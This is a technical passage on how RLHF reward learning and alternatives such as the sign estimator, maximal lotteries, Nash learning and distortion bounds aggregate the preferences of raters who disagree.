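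Siththaranjan and colleagues also show what the pooled model averages. If raters always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile positions in their individual rankings. So pooling does add something up with equal weights, but it adds percentiles instead of utilities. Take five consistent raters, three with one set of utilities and two with another:

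| | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of three raters | 10 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Utilities of two raters | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Mean utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | A |
| Borda score, all drawn equally often | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 | B |
| Borda score, C drawn 10% of the time | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 | A |

A has by far the highest mean utility, and 60 per cent of the raters prefer it to each of the others. The pooled model still ranks B first if the developer samples all three equally often, because every rater prefers B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling can produce a different ranking from mean utility even when the majority prefers the option with the higher mean utility in every pair.

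The last two rows describe the same raters. B overtakes A when C makes up more than 20 per cent of the draws, although nobody's view of A or B has changed and mean utility doesn't depend on the draws. This matters because the candidates usually come from a language model, which may paraphrase one answer many times. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding near-duplicates can change the rewards of unrelated responses. Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to responses with many others close to them, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

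A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows this happening with a real fitting procedure. Each option has a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the mean utility is still the number. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores, which are 0.6 for the option at 0.5 and 0.55 for the option at 1. The option at 1 therefore ranks lower, even though its mean utility is twice as high.

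Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by mean utility if a random rater's deviations from the mean utility of each response are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. Real tastes are unlikely to satisfy this. A rater who likes one rhyming poem more than other people do will probably like the next one more too, and a blunt refusal may divide raters far more than a cautious answer does.

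### Strong preferences in a pool of noisy raters

Consistent raters reveal only rankings, so their pooled labels don't contain the sizes of their utilities. Noisy raters reveal more than rankings, but *The Sign Estimator* gives a two-group example in which the extra information hardly helps.

Let 70 per cent of raters favour an option over its alternative by 1, and let the other 30 per cent oppose it by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses the option 73.1 per cent of the time and the second group about once in 22,000 comparisons. The option's overall win rate is

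0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 0.512,

so the pooled model gives it a reward about 0.05 higher than the alternative's. The mean utility gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3.

Members of the minority already choose the option so rarely that opposing it by 1,000 instead of 10 would lower its win rate by less than 0.002 percentage points. If more than 68.4 per cent of raters favour an option by 1, it wins most comparisons, however much the others would lose.

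Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case with the same structure. A company trains an assistant for college applicants. Most of them come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

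Milder disagreement also distorts the fitted gaps. If every rater prefers A to B by 1, A wins 73.1 per cent of the time and the fitted gap is 1. If half of them prefer A by 2 and half are indifferent, the mean gap is still 1, but A wins only 69.0 per cent of the time and the fitted gap falls to 0.80. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) credits *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) with showing that pooling introduces a variance term, which reflects how widely preferences are spread. *Direct Alignment* also proves that a single reward for the whole population gives a well-defined training problem only if it is an affine combination of different user types' rewards. The plain average is one such combination, but standard DPO does not maximise it.

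Collecting more labels of the same kind can't solve this. A population in which everyone favours the option by 0.05 produces the same win rate as the 70/30 population, although the mean utility gap is 0.05 in the first and −2.3 in the second. An algorithm that receives only anonymous choices between these two options can't tell the populations apart. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every link function that isn't a straight line.

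More information about each rater helps recover the distribution of preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough, given some assumptions about the distribution's structure. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* reaches a similar conclusion about rankings of three or more responses.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses anonymous raters' choices and how long each choice took. It assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which a rater accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. Response times make the population's average preference identifiable, but only if all raters share the same boundary. The shared boundary serves as a common unit, though the paper acknowledges that some raters may be more cautious than others.

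### How pooling weights the raters

The Borda result depends on fitting a separate reward to each response. Reward models instead compute rewards from features, and *The Sign Estimator* analyzes pooling in the simplest such case, where utility is linear in the features. Each rater i has a vector bᵢ of weights on the features. If x is the vector of feature differences between two responses, the rater's utility gap is x·bᵢ, and the mean utility gap is x·b̄, where b̄ is the average of the raters' vectors. A developer who wants to rank responses by mean utility therefore needs the direction of b̄.

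Suppose the feature differences are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. At the best pooled fit b̂, the slope of the loss is zero, so

E[x σ(x·b̂)] = E[x σ(x·bᵢ)],

where the average on the right runs over raters as well as pairs. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal variables, says that E[x σ(x·b)] equals w(b)b, where w(b) is the average slope of the logistic curve at the utility gaps that b produces. The condition becomes

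w(b̂) b̂ = E[w(bᵢ) bᵢ].

The pooled fit thus points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' vectors. A longer vector gets a smaller weight, because strong preferences produce large utility gaps, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. The weight is 0.207 for a vector of length 1 and 0.039 for a vector of length 10, so the second rater has only 1.9 times as much influence on the result as the first, despite having preferences ten times as strong. No rater has more than 1.94 times the influence of one with a vector of length 1.

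For raters with very long vectors, only the vector's direction matters. Dividing each rater's utilities by their standard deviation also removes the effect of length, because under these assumptions the standard deviation of the gaps equals the vector's length. A developer who pools the labels of very consistent raters is therefore close to using the equal-variance unit, probably without knowing it.

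The shrinking weights can reverse a ranking even when raters are spread symmetrically around the mean. In an example from the paper's appendix, half the raters weight two features at 2 and −1, and the other half at 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature shouldn't matter. But the first group's vector is longer, so that group gets a weight of 0.141 while the other gets 0.207. The pooled fit therefore gives the second feature about 23 per cent as much weight as the first.

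If one response scores 0.1 lower than another on the first feature and 1 higher on the second, its mean utility is 0.1 lower and it wins only 48.1 per cent of their comparisons. The pooled model still ranks it higher, because the model has to use the same two weights for every pair, and these weights fit the whole dataset best.

Halpern and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which every rater prefers one response to another but the pooled model ranks them in the opposite order. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with linear reward models. A sum of the raters' utilities with positive weights always ranks the unanimously preferred response higher, so in such cases the pooled reward isn't Harsanyi's sum under any choice of positive weights or units.

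### Siding with the majority on each pair

The sign estimator, which gives the paper its title, uses the same pooled labels with a different loss. Let Y be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The estimator looks for the vector θ of length 1 that minimises

−E[(2Y − 1) sign(x·θ)].

A label adds −1 to the loss if θ ranks the pair as the rater did and 1 if it doesn't. Minimising the loss therefore means matching as many labels as possible, however confident the model is on the pairs it ranks differently.

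To connect majorities with mean utility, the paper assumes that raters' vectors are symmetrically distributed around b̄. Every rater who differs from the mean in one direction then has an equally common mirror image who differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. Take a pair of responses with a mean utility gap of m. A rater and their mirror image have gaps of m + e and m − e for some e, and between them they choose the first response more than half the time if

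σ(m + e) + σ(m − e) > 1.

Because 1 − σ(m − e) = σ(e − m), this is the same as σ(m + e) > σ(e − m), which holds exactly when m is positive, whatever the size of e. The first response therefore wins most of its comparisons with the second exactly when it has the higher mean utility. So b̄ agrees with the majority on every pair, and no other vector makes fewer mistakes. If small feature differences occur in every direction, no other direction does equally well.

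In the two-feature example, the response that wins 48.1 per cent of comparisons has the lower mean utility, and the sign estimator ranks it lower. The proof also works for the normal link or any other increasing link that treats the two responses alike, so the developer needn't know the exact shape of the noise.

However, counting mistakes produces a step function, which gives training no slope to follow, and finding its exact minimum is computationally intractable in general. The researchers therefore approximate each step with an S-shaped curve and sharpen it during training. Using the logistic loss as the approximation would give the standard method again. The guaranteed bound on the angle between the estimate and b̄ also shrinks slowly, roughly with the inverse cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many labels.

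Without symmetry the estimator can fail, as it does for the 70/30 population. The mean utility gap there is −2.3, with most raters somewhat above that and the rest far below. The option still wins 51.2 per cent of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it above the alternative, just as the standard method does. If raters are perfectly consistent, the median utility gap determines the majority choice, and symmetry helps because it makes the median equal to the mean. The new loss doesn't help the students who need the Pell Grant, because no equally large group feels as strongly the other way.

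### A test on simulated raters

Nobody knows the mean utility of real raters, so the researchers built a population in which they could calculate it. They selected 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They then took 43,834 pairs of answers from a helpfulness dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. For every persona and pair, they prompted GPT-4o-mini with a summary of the persona's survey answers and recorded the probability that it would prefer the first answer in the pair.

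They then fitted a vector of 2,880 feature weights to each persona's probabilities, treated these 200 vectors as the truth, and generated pooled labels from them. They measured success by the angle between the estimated vector and the average of the 200, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated.

With 200,000 labels, the standard method was off by about 63° and the sign estimator by about 41°. The standard method ranked about 12 per cent of pairs differently from true mean utility, and the sign estimator about 8 per cent. With twelve times the variance in the personas' differences, the angles rose to 74° and 50°, and the disagreement rates to 18 and 11 per cent. Another method sorted the raters into groups and fitted a separate reward model to each, which requires a record of who gave which label. Two groups did better than ordinary pooling, three or five did worse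 than two, and the sign estimator did better than all of these.

This is good evidence that the standard loss discards usable information. The result is more impressive because the personas' vectors did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But one language model played all 200 people, and its probabilities for two personas on the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Earlier work found that such twins predict people's answers to unseen survey questions with about 88 per cent accuracy, but they may not judge a chatbot's answers as those people would. The simulated raters were also built to have linear utilities, which both methods assume.

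An error of 41° is still large, though some of it must come from estimating 2,880 weights from noisy labels. The disagreement rate counts choosing the slightly worse of two nearly tied options the same as making a disastrous choice, so it doesn't measure how much mean utility either method loses.

The version of the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds tests on real human feedback, where the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method. But predicting choices is close to what the sign estimator is trained to do, and real datasets don't include the true mean utility, so its estimate can't be checked against it.

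### The units behind the target

The sign estimator uses only the winner of each comparison, so it needs no cardinal data, but the claim that it recovers mean utility is still cardinal. Suppose three consistent raters have utility gaps between A and B of 3, 1 and −1. The gaps are symmetrical around their mean of 1, and both the majority and the mean favour A. Multiplying the third rater's utilities by 5 changes the gaps to 3, 1 and −5. Every label stays the same, so the estimator still picks A, but the gaps are no longer symmetrical and their mean favours B. The symmetry assumption is therefore about the raters' units as well as their tastes.

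In the simulation, the Bradley–Terry model sets these units. Each persona's vector comes from its choice probabilities, and the target is the plain average of the vectors, so the simulation again uses the equal-noise unit. More decisive personas therefore get longer vectors. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly define utilities through Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify weighted sums of those utilities.

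The reported errors of 63° and 41° are measured from this average. Someone who thinks the decisive personas are less noisy, but don't care more, would shorten their vectors before averaging. Standard pooling already reduces the influence of long vectors, so some of its apparent bias would count as a correction if the error were measured from the average of the shortened vectors.

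## Aggregation rules that use only rankings

Adding or averaging utilities requires a common unit, which raters' choices don't provide. A developer without one can use rules that depend only on each rater's ranking, or only on how many raters prefer one response to another. Voting theorists have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, and since 2024 several research groups have adapted them to language models.

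Any rule that uses only rankings conflicts with Harsanyi's premises if it treats all raters alike and all responses alike. In the earlier example, two raters rank A, B and C in opposite orders. Nothing in their rankings favours A over C, so the rule must count A and C as equally good. As we saw, given this tie, Harsanyi's premises put B first if both raters' utility for B is 0.6 and last if it is 0.36. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the rule gets at least one of them wrong. It therefore violates either ex ante Pareto or one of the VNM axioms.

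### Majority voting and its cycles

The simplest rule ranks A above B whenever more raters prefer A. Three consistent raters are enough to break it:

- Rater 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Rater 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Rater 3 ranks C over A over B.

Suppose two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use this example, known as a Condorcet cycle, to show that no reward model can represent the majority's preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. They also cite a result that, even with three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

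Majority voting never overrules a unanimous preference between two responses. What it gives up is transitivity, which is one of the VNM axioms.

The Copeland rule restores a ranking by scoring each response by how many others it beats. In the cycle, all three responses score 1 and tie. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, many developers in effect use this rule, because they replace several raters' labels on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by majority, a model fitted this way ranks it first.

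The same holds if each pair has only one label, and Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. The explanation is weak where raters disagree, because the "majority" for each pair is just the one rater who labeled it, and most raters may not share that person's view.

Copeland scores rank responses but not lotteries over them. A system trained to maximize the expected score obeys the VNM axioms but can violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose one rater prefers A to B and B to C, and the other has the reverse ranking. All three responses tie, so the system is indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, even if both raters prefer B.

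### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another way to deal with a cycle is to choose a lottery over responses. Let M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. To compare lotteries p and q, draw one response from each and take the average margin,

Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z),

summed over all pairs. A maximal lottery is one whose average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. One always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick a lottery and one wins what the other loses.

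If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the three-rater cycle, it gives each response a one-third probability. If groups of 40, 35 and 25 per cent held the three rankings instead, the probabilities would be 50 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B and 30 per cent for C.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to language models. The developer fits a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. Two policies then answer the same prompts, and the preference model is used to calculate how often each wins. The developer trains toward the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. Since every policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, no other policy can beat this one more than half the time.

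Halpern and colleagues note that the result is exactly a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, developers approximate it by training the language model against versions of itself and penalizing both players for drifting.

Comparing lotteries in this way violates independence as well as transitivity. In the three-rater cycle, A beats B two-thirds of the time, but an even chance of A or C beats an even chance of B or C only 45.8 per cent of the time, even though both lotteries contain the same chance of C.

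Maximal lotteries can violate ex ante Pareto too. Suppose the three raters also consider a cautious response D, and their VNM utilities are these:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Rater 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

A, B and C still form a cycle, and each beats D by two votes to one. The only maximal lottery therefore assigns a probability of one third to each of A, B and C, and none to D. Every rater has an expected utility of 0.65 from this lottery and 0.9 from D, so all three prefer D to the lottery. This conclusion doesn't require comparing utilities between raters.

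### When a fitted reward overrules everyone

A pooled reward model that gives each response its own number ranks responses by Borda score, so with complete data it respects unanimous preferences. In May 2024, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that this protection can disappear when the reward depends on features of the text. They assume that every rater's ranking and the fitted reward are linear in the same features, and they test two conditions:

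- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one response to another, the reward ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the rule returns that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting fails both, as does fitting with any other convex loss of the usual kind.

In the counterexample, each response has two features. In one version, two-thirds of the raters value the sum of the features, and the rest dislike the first feature and ignore the second. Response A has features (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0). The larger group ranks A over B over C, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C rewards of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0, which requires a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

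Adding a near-copy of each response hardly changes the weights. If the copy of C has features (−0.01, 0.02), both groups prefer it to C. The larger group prefers it because its features have a higher sum, and the smaller group because it has less of the first feature. But the fitted reward ranks the copy below C, because the second feature has almost no weight.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the failure to competition between labels. Disagreement keeps the fitted weights small, so the fit favors pairs where a mistake adds most to the loss, and a mistake on two nearly identical responses adds little. They show that a limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure with a single rater. Suppose a rater gives the two features weights of 0.5 and 1 and compares A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.01, 0.01). The rater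 prefers C to B. If the fitted weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and ranks B above C. A penalty on large weights can have the same effect, so even a reward model fitted to one rater may reverse some of that rater's preferences.

Linear rules that use only the majority's choice on each pair can satisfy pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that every one of them fails Pareto optimality. They therefore designed a rule that satisfies both, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top:

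1. Count how many other responses each response beats by majority.
2. Take the highest-scoring response that is still unranked, and check that some linear reward could produce the ranking so far with this response next.
3. Skip it if every rater prefers another unranked response to it.
4. Repeat for the next position.

Each check requires solving a set of linear inequalities. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of responses, so the rule is practical for short lists.

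The rule outputs a ranking together with any feature weights that produce it, so the developer must get the sizes of the gaps between rewards from somewhere else. The gaps the developer chooses determine which lotteries the trained system prefers. Pareto optimality for single responses doesn't guarantee ex ante Pareto, as the example of the two opposed raters shows.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto failures persist with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer. Choosing the comparisons carefully works better. If the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, although it may still contradict a consistent majority. Real datasets won't meet these conditions, but a developer could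 reweight them to come closer. The voters Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and unanimity is more common among a few principles than among hundreds of raters.

### Ranking policies instead of responses

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) starts from each person's ranking of policies. There are infinitely many policies, so a policy's rank can't be a position such as third. The paper instead represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The set of policies then forms a solid shape, and the paper measures how much of the shape's volume a person ranks above a given policy.

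One of the adapted rules, the proportional veto core, lets any x per cent of the people veto x per cent of the policies. A group blocks a policy if all its members prefer some set of policies to it and the group can veto everything outside that set. The core contains the policies that no group can block. Everyone together can veto any policy that is worse for all of them than some other policy, so the core satisfies ex ante Pareto, up to a small tolerance. The rule does not produce an overall VNM ranking, because it only separates acceptable policies from blocked ones.

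For a single prompt, the policies are the lotteries over responses, and with three responses they form a triangle. Each of the two opposed raters can veto half of the triangle, and blocks B by vetoing every policy they don't prefer to B. If they value B at 0.6, each prefers 40 per cent of the triangle to B and would have to veto the other 60 per cent, so neither can block B. If they value B at 0.36, each prefers 64 per cent and would have to veto only 36 per cent, so either can block it. The rule distinguishes the two cases because a ranking of policies includes preferences between lotteries. The rule therefore needs much richer data than a ranking of responses.

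Volume also depends on how the developer lists the responses. If C is listed twice, the rater who likes C best and values B at 0.6 prefers 64 per cent of the lotteries to B and can now block it.

### Keeping several reward functions

A developer can also use several reward functions instead of merging the raters' views into one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of weighted reward functions in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the three-rater cycle, an ensemble with one function per rater, each weighted one third, reproduces every two-to-one majority, which no single reward can do.

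The method doesn't require records of who gave which label. It adds one reward function at a time, trains it on the remaining errors, and adjusts the weights. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but a small ensemble can come close. If we could pick k raters at random and copy their preferences, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 functions has a squared error of 0.01 or less.

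In the experiments, the ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward. A single reward is easy to beat on this measure because it in effect predicts that everyone agrees on every pair. Many mixtures of preferences produce the same shares, so the ensemble's reward functions needn't correspond to any real group of raters.

What the developer gives up depends on how the ensemble is used. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or a consensus answer, matching each user with one reward function, or picking a function at random for each request. In the example with three raters and answers A, B, C and D, random picking selects each rater's favourite a third of the time. Everyone again gets 0.65 on average, while D would give them 0.9. Matching gives each rater their own favourite, worth 1, and needs no overall ranking. But it works only for answers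 that affect nobody but the user, and a rule about when to refuse dangerous requests affects other people.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Researchers use distortion to measure how much average utility a rule can lose by ignoring utilities. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility that the rule obtains. A rule with a distortion of 2 may therefore obtain only half of the average utility that was possible.

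Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for training methods. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where the steepness η is the same for everyone. If a user chooses a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1 per cent of comparisons, η is about 4.60.

Some loss is unavoidable, because populations with different best responses can produce identical data. At this value of η, the argument runs as follows:

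1. Let 18.7 per cent of users value A at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other response at 0.1.
2. The minority chooses A over any other response 99 per cent of the time, and the majority does so 38.7 per cent of the time. A's overall win rate is 50 per cent. All users are indifferent among the other responses, so those pairs split evenly too.
3. A's average utility is 0.187, and every other response's is 0.081.
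4. Swap A and B in everyone's utilities. B is now the best response, but every pair still splits evenly.

If each user makes only one comparison, the labels are coin tosses in both populations, and no amount of data shows which response is best. With ten responses, a guess yields 0.092 on average, about half of the best. As the number of responses grows and the majority's utilities shrink towards zero, the ratio approaches

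(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is 2.34 when η is 4.60.

Nash learning never does worse than this. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the logistic curve also satisfies

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(Lu − ℓv),

where L is 1/4 and ℓ is (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. Averaging over users and responses turns the left side into a win rate minus a half, which is at least zero. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least ℓ/L times the best, and L/ℓ is the bound above.

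The guarantees for standard reward learning are worse:

| | Standard reward learning | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the starting model | At least about η when η is large; at most 5.5 when η is 4.60 | About η/2 when η is large; 2.34 when η is 4.60 |
| With a limit on drift | Can grow exponentially with η | The same as without a limit |

If the developer draws the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, standard reward learning can have unlimited distortion.

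An example with three responses shows why limiting drift from the starting model does so much damage. Suppose 96 per cent of users value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4 per cent value only B, at 1. C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B, and B beats C slightly more often than A does (4.9 against 4.6 per cent of the time), so the pooled reward ranks B above A. The starting model almost never produces C, so with drift limited, training can only shift probability between A and B. The trained model therefore answers B, which has an average utility of 0.04, when A would have given 0.21. Nash learning compares A with B directly, and A wins 70 per cent of the time.

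In a follow-up, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the Nash guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. They calculated distortion by treating a rating point as worth the same to everyone.

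All these scores depend on comparing utilities between people, which the rules themselves don't do. In the example with the hidden best response, A has the highest average utility because most users' utilities run only from 0 to 0.1. If everyone's utilities had the same range, A would average 0.187 and the others 0.813, so picking a response at random would be nearly optimal. Gölz and colleagues give all users the same η, and so adopt the equal-noise unit, which treats less consistent users as caring less.

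Unlike Harsanyi's sum, distortion also requires a common zero point. Adding 0.1 to every utility in the example would lower the ratio from 2.3 to 1.6 without changing anyone's gains or losses.

### Accepting the loss or estimating utilities

Someone who thinks utilities can't be compared between people can reply to these bounds that there is no average utility for a rule to lose. Sen's impossibility result lends this some support, since Arrow's conditions still can't all be met when each rater's own cardinal scale is added. Ge and colleagues reach a similar practical position for a different reason. They think statistical estimation suits raters who are noisy observers of a shared truth, but they would judge a rule by conditions such as Pareto optimality when raters have legitimate differences in values.

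Rankings of individual options discard how each rater would choose between gambles, as well as comparisons between people. All three raters in the earlier table prefer D to the maximal lottery, and each judges this on their own scale. A developer who rejects interpersonal comparisons therefore still has a reason to ask raters about gambles, for example by having them rank policies.

Others would rather estimate utilities imperfectly than ignore them. Gölz and colleagues ask whether a little extra information could overcome their lower bound. That information might come from willingness to pay or, as the survey by Halpern and colleagues describes, from asking raters to pick the best of three responses. Even rough estimates can help when some people have much more at stake than others. In the population with the hidden best response, A has the highest total if the minority's unit is worth at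 least 43 per cent of what the developer assumes. A developer who overestimated that unit by a factor of two would still correctly choose A, whereas the win rates alone would not be enough to identify it as the best response.

Small errors in the units change the winner only when the totals are close, and then the wrong choice loses little average utility. Large errors can lose much more, for example if the developer mistakes a very consistent rater for one who cares ten times as much.
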